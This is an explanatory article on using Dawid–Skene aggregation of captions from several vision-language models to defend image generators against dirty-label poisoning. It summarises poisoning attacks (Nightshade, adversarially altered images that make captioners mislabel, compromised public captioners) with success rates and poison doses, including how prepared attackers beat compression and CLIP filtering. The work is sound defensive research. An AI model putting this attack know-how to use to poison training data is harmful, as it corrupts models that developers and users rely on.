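# Dawid–Skene aggregation of captions from several vision-language models as a defence against dirty-label poisoning

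## How do false captions get into training data, and why use several captioners?

A text-to-image model, or image generator, turns a written prompt into a picture. It learns how words relate to appearances from millions or billions of images with captions, so whoever controls the captions has some control over the pictures it generates. Developers now use vision-language models (VLMs), programs that describe images in text, to write most of these captions. Researchers have shown that an attacker can make VLMs describe images wrongly.

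Dawid–Skene aggregation, one candidate defence, is a statistical method that combines the labels several annotators give to the same items. It estimates how reliable each annotator is from their disagreements alone. Here the annotators are captioners, which are VLMs that write captions for training images, and a panel is a set of captioners that all describe the same images. No published study appears to have tested the defence end to end on poisoned captions, so the case for it relies on measurements of the attacks and calculations about the method.

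### From alt-text to machine-written captions

Early image generators learned from captions taken from the web page where each image appeared, usually from the alt-text, which a browser shows when the image fails to load. In 2023 Betker, Goh and colleagues noted in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* that such text tends to leave out objects such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of things, their colours and sizes, and any writing in the picture. It is also often wrong. One of their examples is a photograph of an iron on a quilt, with the alt-text "is he finished...just about!"

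To remedy this, Betker and colleagues built a captioner and used it to rewrite the dataset's captions. They trained otherwise identical generators on different kinds of caption, and those trained mostly on long synthetic captions produced images that matched their prompts better. DALL-E 3, the OpenAI generator that came out of this work, was trained on a mixture of 95% synthetic captions and 5% original text. Betker and colleagues also warned that a captioner may have hard-to-detect habits that become biases in the generator. They were thinking of punctuation, caption length and how captions begin, but a captioner that regularly called statues cats would pass that error to the generator in the same way.

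*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the documentation of 13 generators and found usable information on training data for ten. For nine of the ten, the documentation mentions images from the internet. All eight that date from DALL-E 3 or later use VLM captions. OpenAI and Google used in-house captioners, while the developers of the other six used VLMs that anyone can download.

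Later disclosures point the same way. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey from April 2026, concludes that the industry has standardised on VLM captioning, though *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) also notes that the makers of two leading closed systems, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana, publish almost nothing about how they build them. The open reports differ mainly in how elaborate the captioning is:

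- *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes one captioner, for example Qwen2.5-VL, that writes the description and a structured record of the image's properties in a single pass.
- The captioner in *Z-Image* (2025) first transcribes any text in the image and then writes captions of five types. It also receives background information about the image, because without it the captioner more often invents the names of people and landmarks.
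- *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports large-scale recaptioning in Chinese and English.
- *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) sets out four kinds of caption, and its account of the data does not name the captioner.
- *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses two VLM passes on its fine-tuning data. The second pass sees the output of the first, so it is a revision more than a second opinion.

Captioners also make mistakes without an attack. The pipeline in *VIVECaption* (2026) uses a separate fine-tuned model to identify the characters in a picture before the captioner describes it. Any method that looks for sabotage in captions has to distinguish it from these ordinary mistakes.

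### Dirty-label poisoning and its repair

Dirty-label poisoning corrupts a model by training it on examples whose labels do not match their content. An image generator trained on enough pictures of cats captioned as dogs will draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. For years this attack looked impractical against image generators, because attackers often had to control a fifth of a classifier's training data to corrupt it, and image generators train on several hundred million images.

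*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) showed why that comparison misleads. The attack's success depends on how many clean images of the target concept the generator has seen, and for most concepts these are a tiny share of the training set. In LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of concepts each appear in under 0.04% of the captions. Even "dog" appears in only about 0.1%. The team trained a generator from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each target concept. Adding 500 crudely mismatched pairs made it fail on the target concept 77% of the time, as judged by an automatic classifier, and 1,000 pairs raised that to 92%. Three pretrained generators had seen far more clean images of each concept, but they still failed in more than 90% of cases after further training that included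 1,000 mismatched pairs.

Recaptioning undoes this kind of attack with almost no extra effort. Given the picture of a cat, the captioner produces the caption "cat", which replaces the false text. A recipe like DALL-E 3's, which keeps 5% of the original text, still lets in a little of the false text. Plain dirty-label poisoning is therefore mostly a problem for developers who still train on web text.

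Nightshade, the attack that gives the paper its name, needs only about 100 images. It leaves the caption true and changes the image so that the generator learns the wrong features from it. Checking captions doesn't help against this attack because every captioner on a panel would report the right label, so caption aggregation defends only against false captions.

### Altered images

Wu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could get a false caption past the recaptioning step by changing the picture instead of the text. An altered image here is one with changes that a person wouldn't notice but that make an otherwise accurate captioner describe it wrongly. For example, a photograph of a statue still looks like a statue to a person, but the captioner describes it as a cat. The developer's own pipeline then files the statue under "cat", so recaptioning has created a dirty-label example.

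The first stage of their experiment tested attacks on three open captioners that practitioners have used for this work (LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM), using two collections of more than 500,000 images each and 25 pairs of a true and a false concept. An attempt counted as a success only if the caption named the false concept, did not name the true one, and was closer to a picture of the false concept according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text and an image match. Across the three captioners, success rates ran from 0.71 to 0.73 on LAION-Aesthetics and from 0.89 to 0.93 on Photo-Concept-Bucket, which has many detailed, high-resolution photographs. The false captions were of normal length and quality, and rewording the request to the captioner made little difference. The attacker had full access to the captioner, which is a fair assumption when the developer uses a public one.

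The second stage measured the damage to generators. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open generator, on sets with different numbers of altered images, then prompted it for each of the 25 target concepts and used CLIP to classify each generated image as one of 100 concepts. Poisoning success is the share of generated images that CLIP did not classify as the concept in the prompt. Even an unpoisoned generator scores 0.09 on this measure.

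| Altered images per concept | Total for 25 concepts | Share of a 12,500-image set | Poisoning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.09 |
| 25 | 625 | 5% | 0.58 |
| 50 | 1,250 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 75 | 1,875 | 15% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 20% | 0.89 |
| 125 | 3,125 | 25% | 0.95 |

The first and last columns are measurements, and the middle two are calculated on the assumption that the fine-tuning set stayed at 12,500 pairs throughout, the size Wu and colleagues give for the main experiment.

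More than half of the rise comes with the first 25 images, which is alarming. But at the highest dose, as the third column shows, a quarter of all the fine-tuning images were poison, a share no outsider could expect to reach in a large web crawl. The team's single run from scratch, with Stable Diffusion 1.5, is closer to a realistic case. It used 500 altered images for each of 25 concepts, which is 0.1% of the roughly 500,000 pairs per concept and about 2.5% in total, and poisoning success was 0.97. Half a million images is still a small training set, though. Shan and colleagues found, for their own attack, that the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the clean data on the concept, so neither 125 nor 500 images should be taken as the number needed to corrupt a commercial generator. That number would be higher for common concepts than for rare ones.

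The dose figures also need careful reading because every altered image in these fine-tuning runs had already fooled the captioner. At a mislabelling rate of 0.72, an attacker would need to place about 174 images to get 125 false captions, and more if the crawler missed some.

Later training may also remove part of the effect. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning, then trained it further on clean signals of human preference. The poisoning faded as this training continued. In their survey, every generator with a public technical report since August 2025 went through such a stage. Wu and colleagues did not put their generators through one after poisoning them.

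Wu and colleagues compressed the altered images before showing them to the captioner, but trained the generator on the uncompressed files. The mislabelling rate fell to zero and poisoning success fell to 0.04, no worse than for a clean generator. The altered pixels therefore did no measurable harm once the captions were right. Although it was a side effect of another test, this is the paper's most useful result for a defence that works on captions, because it means a developer who can recover the correct label does not need to find or discard the altered images.

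Compression alone is not enough, because an attacker who anticipated it brought the mislabelling rate back to 0.89. Filtering out pairs with a low CLIP score, a step that *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* includes in its pipeline, also failed against an attacker who had prepared for it. The filter discarded 5% of the clean data and removed every altered image from the basic attack, but only 6% of those from the prepared attacker.

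### Two different threats

After recaptioning, a false caption can come from an altered image or from a compromised captioner, a model that systematically miscaptions even unaltered images. Such a model might write "cat" for every statue. There is much less published evidence on this second threat. Duan and colleagues mention the poisoning of captioning models in a short background paragraph, and Wu and colleagues test only sound captioners. But a developer who downloads a public captioner trusts whoever trained and uploaded it, and several recent projects use the same family of models. *GPIC* (2026), a corpus of 100 million images, takes all its captions from one member of the Qwen3-VL family, which is related to the captioner that Qwen-Image used.

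A compromised captioner repeats its fault across images, so its record over thousands of statues differs from those of the other captioners. An altered image can mislead a captioner that is reliable on everything else, which barely changes that captioner's overall record. If the alteration transfers to other captioners, several can be wrong at once. A method that judges captioners by their records is therefore much better at countering compromised captioners than altered images.

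### Asking several captioners

Some developers already use several captioners for reasons unrelated to attacks. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) recaptioned 103.8 million images with four VLMs, because a single captioner narrows the range of wording and can make a generator worse on unfamiliar prompts. Using several captioners can take a lot of compute. Recaptioning for *MONET* took about 138,000 GPU-hours (79% of roughly 175,000), compared with about 1,500 for the single small captioner in *GPIC*. The hardware and the models differ, so the extra captioners explain only part of that gap.

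MONET keeps several captions per image as alternative descriptions and does not take a vote among them. In *SANA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) also caption each image with several VLMs, then draw one caption at random, favouring those with high CLIP scores. Wu and colleagues imitated this scheme with three captioners. When the pipeline always took the highest-scoring caption, an attacker who had prepared for CLIP succeeded in 99% of cases, a higher rate than with one captioner. With the most random selection, the rate fell to 38%. That is close to the one in three expected if each altered image fooled only the captioner it was made for. If so, two of the three captions were correct for almost every altered image, but the pipeline did not take a majority vote.

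Majority voting does count. Each captioner describes the image, the developer reduces each description to a caption label (a single category such as "cat" or "statue"), and the label with the most votes wins. Suppose there are two possible labels and three captioners, each right with probability *p*, whose errors are independent of one another. The majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

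For *p* = 0.9 this comes to 0.972, so the vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If one of the three captioners is compromised and always gives the wrong label for this concept, the vote is right only when the other two are both right, which happens with probability 0.81. The vote still defeats the attacker most of the time, but it is less accurate than either honest captioner alone. If two of the three give the attacker's label, the vote always fails. These calculated figures assume that the captioners err independently, and an attack on several captioners at once would break that assumption.

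Giving every captioner an equal vote can make the labels worse even without an attacker. Suppose one captioner is right 95% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, again with two labels and independent errors. The majority is right in 81.6% of cases, which is much worse than the strong captioner alone. A developer who knew the three accuracies would follow the strong captioner. In practice nobody has checked the true labels of a hundred million images, so the developer sees only that the captioners disagree and has to work out from that whose vote should count for more.

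## How does the Dawid–Skene model estimate reliability without known answers?

Clinicians who assess the same patient often record different findings, and a hospital may have no record of which is correct. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Their data, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalyse in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, come from five anaesthetists who graded the pre-operative health of 45 patients on a four-point scale. All five worked from the same standard form for each patient, and one of them graded all the patients three times, several weeks apart.

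Dawid and Skene treated every anaesthetist as fallible and estimated the true grades together with the error rates. Walter and Irwig warn that treating the most senior anaesthetist's grades as correct biases the estimated error rates of the others, because each of the senior's mistakes then counts against any colleague who was right.

### What agreement rates reveal

In the earlier example, one captioner is right 95% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, with two possible labels and independent errors. Two captioners agree when both are right or both are wrong. The strong captioner therefore agrees with each weak one on 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 59% of images, while the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. A developer can measure these agreement rates without knowing any true labels.

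The counts are enough to recover the accuracies. Let *d* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a captioner that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For any pair, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate equals the product of their two values of *d*. Here the products are 0.18 for the strong captioner with each weak one, and 0.04 for the two weak ones. For the strong captioner this gives

*d*² = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81,

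so *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.95. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, get their first estimates this way when a single accuracy describes each annotator.

The square root could also be −0.9. A panel that was wrong as often as this one is right would produce the same agreement rates, so the developer has to assume that the captioners are, on the whole, better than guessing. The estimate also depends on distinguishing an agreement rate of 52% from one of 50%. Chance alone moves an agreement rate by about five percentage points in a sample of 100 images, and by about half a point in a sample of 10,000.

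It matters even more that the captioners make their mistakes independently. If the two weak captioners shared enough mistakes to agree on 59% of images instead of 52%, the same formula would estimate all three captioners' accuracy at 71%, and the strong one would lose its advantage.

### The model

Captioners do not make all mistakes equally often. One may recognise nearly every cat and still call many statues cats. The Dawid–Skene model therefore gives each captioner a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the captioner can report. An example with invented numbers:

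| True label | Reports "cat" | Reports "statue" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Statue | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Captioner *j*'s matrix has entries θⱼ(*k*, *l*), the probability that it reports label *l* when the true label is *k*. Each row adds up to 1, so with *K* labels the matrix has *K*(*K* − 1) free numbers, which is two for two labels and 90 for ten. The share of images whose true label is *k* is π(*k*).

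In the model, an image first receives a true label according to the frequencies π. Each captioner's vote is then a random draw from the row of its matrix that belongs to that label. The likelihood is the probability of all the observed votes under a given set of frequencies and matrices. If *y*ᵢⱼ is the vote of captioner *j* on image *i*, the likelihood is

*L* = ∏ᵢ Σₖ π(*k*) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ).

The sum over *k* is there because nobody knows the true label, so every possibility contributes. The product over *i* multiplies across images.

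The innermost product multiplies probabilities across captioners, which is correct only if their errors are conditionally independent. This means that, once the true label is fixed, one captioner's error gives no information about another's. Captioners may still agree very often, because they are describing the same cat. But if two captioners each call 10% of statues cats, the model predicts that both will do so on 1% of statues. If they always mislabel the same statues, the real figure is 10%.

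The matrix is also the same for every image. If a captioner errs on 10% of statues, the model assigns it a 10% chance of error on every statue, whether the photograph is clear, blurred or altered.

### From votes to a posterior

If the developer knew the frequencies and the matrices, Bayes' rule would give the posterior, which is the probability of each true label given all the votes on an image:

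*q*ᵢ(*k*) = π(*k*) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ π(*m*) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*m*, *y*ᵢⱼ).

Passonneau and Carpenter work through a small case in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014). Category 1 covers 20% of the items and category 2 covers 80%. Two annotators vote for category 1, and a more accurate third annotator votes for category 2. If the true category were 1, they would cast these votes with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If it were 2, the probabilities would be 0.40, 0.30 and 0.8. Multiplying each set of three probabilities together, and then by the category's frequency, gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2. Category 1 therefore has a posterior probability of only 0.11, although it won the majority vote. Its rarity explains part of this, but its posterior would still be only 0.34 if the two categories were equally common.

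### Expectation-maximisation

Neither the true labels nor the error rates are known at the start, but each can be estimated from the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a rough guess at the labels, uses it to estimate the error rates, uses those rates to infer the labels again, and repeats the two steps.

Suppose the developer knows the true labels. The log-likelihood then splits into separate sums, one for the label frequencies and one for each row of each captioner's matrix. If captioner *j* reported label *l* on *n*(*l*) of the images whose true label is *k*, row *k* of its matrix contributes Σₗ *n*(*l*) log θⱼ(*k*, *l*). Because the row must add up to 1, this sum is largest when each probability is proportional to its count. The best estimate of each probability is therefore the observed frequency, such as the share of images whose true label is "cat" that the captioner called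 "cat".

When the labels are unknown, EM uses fractions of images. An image with a posterior of 0.6 for "cat" counts as 0.6 of a cat and 0.4 of a statue. The maximisation step, or M-step, computes the same frequencies from these fractional counts:

π(*k*) = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ(*k*) / (number of images)

θⱼ(*k*, *l*) = [Σ *q*ᵢ(*k*) over the images that *j* labelled *l*] / [Σ *q*ᵢ(*k*) over all images].

The expectation step, or E-step, puts the new frequencies and matrices into Bayes' rule and recalculates every posterior. Dawid and Skene called the EM algorithm "slow but sure". Dempster, Laird and Rubin set out its general form in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* and proved that no round of it can lower the likelihood.

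### One round by hand

In an invented example, three captioners, A, B and C, describe seven images. The starting guess for each image is the share of votes for "cat".

| Image | A | B | C | Starting guess for "cat" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | statue | statue | cat | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| 4 | statue | statue | cat | 1/3 | 0.27 |
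| 5 | statue | cat | statue | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| 6 | statue | cat | statue | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| 7 | statue | cat | cat | 2/3 | 0.60 |

The M-step adds up the starting guesses, which come to 4 cats and 3 statues, so π(cat) = 4/7 and π(statue) = 3/7. Captioner A reported "cat" only on images 1 and 2, which hold 2 of the 4 cats and none of the 3 statues. Captioner B reported "cat" on images 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, which hold 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 10/3 cats and 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 5/3 statues. Captioner C has the same totals as B.

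| Captioner | "Cat" votes on cats | "Cat" votes on statues |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0/3 = 0 |
| B | (10/3)/4 = 0.83 | (5/3)/3 = 0.56 |
| C | (10/3)/4 = 0.83 | (5/3)/3 = 0.56 |

The E-step for image 7, where A voted "statue" and the others "cat", compares

cat: 4/7 × 1/2 × 5/6 × 5/6 = 0.198

statue: 3/7 × 1 × 5/9 × 5/9 = 0.132,

and the posterior for "cat" is 0.198/(0.198 + 0.132) = 0.60. For image 3, the two products are 4/7 × 1/2 × 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.040 and 3/7 × 1 × 4/9 × 5/9 = 0.106, which gives 0.27. Images 4 to 6 come out the same way. Images 1 and 2 stay at 1 because A's estimated probability of calling a statue a cat is zero.

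After one round the majority still wins on image 7, but by a smaller margin. Further rounds lower the image's posterior for "cat" to 0.54, 0.48 and 0.40, and eventually to zero. EM ends by estimating that A is right on all seven images and that B and C each call three of the five statues cats. A was in the minority only once, while B and C were each outvoted twice, both times when voting "cat". Successive rounds therefore give their "cat" votes less weight, until together they no longer outweigh A's vote.

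Seven images are far too few to trust such a result, but the same arithmetic works for a hundred million and need not take much longer. Pullin and colleagues point out that items with identical votes contribute the same amount to the likelihood, so a program can process each pattern of votes once and multiply by the number of items that share it. Three captioners and ten labels can produce only 1,000 patterns.

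### How much each vote weighs

Logarithms turn the products in Bayes' rule into sums, and the result looks like a weighted vote. With two labels, the log of the posterior odds of "cat" against "statue" is

log[π(cat)/π(statue)] + Σⱼ log[θⱼ(cat, *y*ⱼ)/θⱼ(statue, *y*ⱼ)].

Suppose a captioner has the same accuracy *p* on both labels. If it votes "cat", its term is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If it votes "statue", the term has the same size and the opposite sign. Its vote therefore has the weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

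| Accuracy *p* | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that these weights are optimal when the voters err independently and their accuracies are known. A captioner with an accuracy of 0.9 outweighs five with an accuracy of 0.6, and one that guesses at random has no effect. A captioner that is right only 10% of the time has as much influence as one that is right 90% of the time, but in the opposite direction, so when it says "cat", the model counts that as strong evidence for "statue". To use such a captioner, the model must first infer that it is usually wrong, which is harder when the captioner is adversarial and others collude with it.

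For the panel with accuracies of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 2.94, 0.41 and 0.41, so the two weak captioners together cannot outvote the strong one.

This changes when there are more labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives an optimal weight of log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a voter with accuracy *p* choosing among *K* labels, if its errors fall evenly on all the wrong ones. With ten labels, the strong captioner's weight is 5.14 and each weak one's is 2.60, so two weak captioners that agree now narrowly outvote the strong one. Their agreement is strong evidence because honest mistakes scattered over nine wrong labels rarely coincide. An attacker who steers several captioners to the same false label would benefit from the weight this gives to agreement.

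A single weight per annotator is a simplification because votes for different labels can carry different amounts of evidence. The captioner in the example matrix above calls 95% of cats and 60% of statues "cat". Its "cat" vote adds only log(0.95/0.60) = 0.46 in favour of a cat, while its "statue" vote adds log(0.40/0.05) = 2.08 in favour of a statue. Passonneau and Carpenter found a similar habit in an annotator who labelled meanings of the verb "help". When this person chose the first dictionary sense, the correct one was often the sixth, so even the wrong answers carried information. If an annotator picks "cat" 90% of the time whatever the picture shows, the terms for that annotator's votes are all zero.

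### When the votes determine the parameters

Two captioners are not enough to estimate reliability. If there are two possible labels, the captioners' votes can form four patterns, which give three independent frequencies. The model has five unknowns: the frequency of one label and two error rates for each captioner. With a third captioner, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

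A model can have at least as many observed frequencies as parameters and still not have a unique solution. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations. It has 14 parameters and 15 independent frequencies, yet infinitely many sets of parameter values produce the same frequencies. They use Joseph Kruskal's theorem on three-way tables to find a condition that does guarantee a unique solution. The theorem applies when three observed variables are independent given the hidden class.

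*Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) uses the theorem in a form that fits a panel of captioners. With three captioners, two of the confusion matrices must have full rank, which means that no row is a weighted combination of the others. In the third matrix, no two rows may be proportional, so that captioner must not give the same mixture of answers for any two labels, such as cat and statue. Each label must also occur in the data. With more than three captioners, the developer can put them into three groups and treat each group's combined votes as one observation.

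Allman and colleagues show that many such models are "generically" identifiable, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen set of parameters has zero probability of being one. A panel can still be close to an exception, as the weak captioners with 52% agreement were, and it then needs a great many images. All these results also assume conditional independence.

Even in the best case, the votes do not determine which hidden class has which name. Swapping the classes "cat" and "statue", along with the matching rows of each matrix, leaves the likelihood unchanged, which statisticians call label switching. With *K* labels there are *K*! equivalent solutions, or more than 3.6 million for ten labels. To choose among them, the developer needs either some labels checked by people or an outside assumption, usually that captioners name the right label more often than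 any particular wrong one.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to only two language models. Votes from two annotators could not have determined the error rates on their own, so the study started the estimates from 400 human labels and added prior assumptions that favoured correct answers.

### Starting values, priors and the spectral method

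EM converges to a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the global maximum. If every posterior starts out equal, EM makes no progress, because the rows of each confusion matrix are identical and the E-step returns the same posteriors. Most users start from the majority vote, which *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) says is more natural for crowdsourced labels and requires less computation than the spectral alternative.

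In the table of seven images, EM ends up following A if it starts from the vote shares, but stays with B if it starts from B's labels. The two solutions have exactly the same likelihood, so the data alone would not rule out the one that follows B. But if B's labels are all correct, C reports "cat" for both statues and for only three of the five cats, which is worse than guessing. Requiring every captioner to do better than guessing would therefore rule that solution out.

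The zero in A's matrix also causes a problem. After one round, a "cat" vote from A makes the estimated probability of a cat exactly 1, however many other votes disagree. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, including in the 1979 paper, and that these are rarely plausible.

The usual remedy is a prior, which works roughly like adding imaginary votes to the counts. By default, their software adds the equivalent of eight votes per row, 60% of them correct. In the seven-image example, that would raise A's estimated rate of calling statues cats from 0 to about 0.29, because the eight imaginary votes outweigh the three real ones. With thousands of statues, the prior would have little effect. Passonneau and Carpenter added only a fraction of a vote to each cell, to keep the arithmetic stable.

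Zhang and colleagues replaced the majority-vote start with one that has a guarantee. Their method divides the annotators into three groups, averages the votes within each group, and measures how often the groups' answers occur together, in pairs and in threes. Under conditional independence, these joint frequencies are sums with one term for each true label, and a standard decomposition separates the terms. Each term gives one true label's frequency and the groups' typical answers to it, but does not identify which label it is. The method assigns each term the label that matches the group's most common answer. It then estimates each annotator's matrix by comparing that annotator's votes with those of another group, and EM refines the result.

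The guarantee has four main conditions:

- every label occurs, and every annotator labels some items;
- the average confusion matrix of each group is invertible;
- each group is, on average, more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one;
- for every pair of labels, at least some annotators respond differently to the two.

With enough items, the starting matrices are then as accurate as desired with high probability. With enough annotators as well, one round of EM labels every item correctly. The number of items in the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of possible labels, so doubling the possible labels multiplies it by 32, although Zhang and colleagues say it may be possible to lower this requirement.

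For a small panel, only the guarantee about the matrices is useful. With two possible labels, annotators who are 90% accurate, a million images and 95% confidence, the formula for perfect labelling gives about 33 annotators, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Three captioners that are each 90% accurate will mislabel 2.8% of images, even if the developer knows their error rates exactly.

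### Results on real annotations

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on five sets of human annotations with known true labels. The dog task, sorting ImageNet photographs into four breeds, is the closest to captioning. The last three columns show the percentage of items each method mislabelled. The votes per item are calculated from the published totals.

| Task | Labels | Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, majority start | Dawid–Skene, spectral start |
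|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 2 | 39 | 24.07 | 11.11 | 10.09 |
| Textual entailment | 2 | 10 | 10.31 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| Document quality | 2 | 4.6 | 34.86 | 30.02 | 29.80 |
| Dog breeds | 4 | 9.1 | 19.58 | 16.66 | 16.89 |
| Web search relevance | 5 | 5.8 | 26.93 | 15.74 | 15.86 |

Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote on every task, though the size of the gain varied a lot. In the two tasks with about five votes per item, which most resemble a panel of captioners, Dawid–Skene made about 14% fewer errors than the majority vote in one and about 41% fewer in the other. The choice of starting point made little difference.

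Passonneau and Carpenter's results are harder to judge because no answer key existed. They had 228 online workers label the meanings of 45 words in about 1,000 sentences per word, with up to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the words, 80% of the inferred labels had a posterior above 0.99. The labels cost $0.33 each, compared with $0.70 for those from trained students. But the students' labels matched the workers' most common answer more often than they matched the model's. Passonneau and Carpenter argue that the model was right more often, but neither the data nor the high posteriors can settle this. The posteriors are only as reliable as the model's assumption that annotators make errors independently. One of the two had seen this assumption fail in an earlier project, where annotators missed the same hard-to-spot names.

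The evidence is more mixed for language models, which have now replaced people in many of these tasks. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), which proposes a method of the same name, tested several ways of combining scores from language models that grade texts. It used 100 random panels of five models and measured how closely the combined scores matched the order of texts by human rating, with 1 for a perfect match.

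| Benchmark | Items in full set | Mean, 50 items | Dawid–Skene, 50 items | Mean, full set | Dawid–Skene, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 1,600 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.543 | 0.561 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 360 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.717 |
| WMT22 (translation) | 19,725 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.434 | 0.438 |

On all three benchmarks, Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average with 50 items but better with the full sets. On a five-point scale it has to estimate 20 numbers per grader, and 50 items are too few for that. AGORA beat both methods in every comparison by using the order of the rating scale, so that a 4 counts as closer to a 5 than to a 1. Caption labels such as "cat" and "statue" have no such order, so this advantage would not carry over to them.

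*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combined labels from eleven language models by majority vote rather than Dawid–Skene. Its reasons include earlier studies in which majority vote did better with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators because the more complex models fitted noise. Ai and colleagues prove that majority vote is optimal when all annotators are equally accurate, under the same assumptions they use for their weights, so estimating separate weights in that case can only add error.

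When the models differ, weighting helps a little. Ai and colleagues used a simpler relative of Dawid–Skene that estimates one accuracy per model using only the agreement between models. With four strong models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, their weighted vote scored 90.4% and the majority vote 89.3%, though the best single model scored 91.0%. Weighting helped more on the 13,886 questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer, but the weighted vote was still right only 25% of the time, compared with 17% for the majority vote.

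Simulations give larger gains. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points when no simulated annotator was adversarial. The lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they gave false positives, an imbalance that a confusion matrix can describe. The simulated votes were independent by design, which favours the model.

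A language model's error rates can also change with its instructions. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that choices such as prompt wording or the model used could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A confusion matrix therefore describes a captioner together with its prompt, and a developer who changes either should re-estimate the matrix.

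Most captioning projects have far more images than any of these studies had items, but the images are spread over many labels. A concept that appears in 0.04% of captions, a higher share than most concepts have in LAION-Aesthetic, would have about five images in a fine-tuning set of 12,500. The row for that concept in each captioner's confusion matrix has one cell per label, and five images are too few to estimate them all. The Dawid–Skene model's performance on captions will therefore depend on how many labels the developer keeps.

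## How can free-text captions become labels that the model can use?

The Dawid–Skene model counts how often a captioner reports each label, so every vote has to come from a list that stays the same from image to image. Captions are sentences, and two captioners rarely write the same one. Suppose a photograph shows a white marble statue of a woman in a park, next to a wooden bench, with two pigeons on its shoulders. Three captioners describe it:

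- **A:** "A white marble statue beside a wooden bench, with two pigeons on its shoulders."
- **B:** "A stone sculpture of a woman in a park, with three pigeons perched on it."
- **C:** "A white cat sitting on a wooden bench in a park."

C's caption is the kind an attacker wants, and B's is right except for the number of pigeons. The captions are invented, and the calculations below that use them are only illustrations.

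### One main concept per caption

The simplest conversion uses a program, called an extractor, to keep only the main thing that each caption describes. The extractor finds "statue" in A, "sculpture" in B and "cat" in C. A synonym list then changes "sculpture" to "statue", so the votes are "statue", "statue" and "cat".

Researchers who count invented objects in captions already use such lists. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) maps words to the 80 object types of MSCOCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so that "player" counts as "person". Some phrases need special care, because matching single words would count a "hot dog" as a dog and a "statue of a cat" as a cat. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives the example of mapping "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" to "dog". This avoids false alarms when one caption is more specific than another, but the votes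 would not reveal an attack that changed every poodle to a chihuahua.

The developer also has to decide which concepts go on the list. Wu and colleagues drew theirs from the 100 most frequent concepts in each dataset. A developer who did the same would need an extra label, "other", for everything else. Rare concepts would all get that label, although they take the least poison to corrupt.

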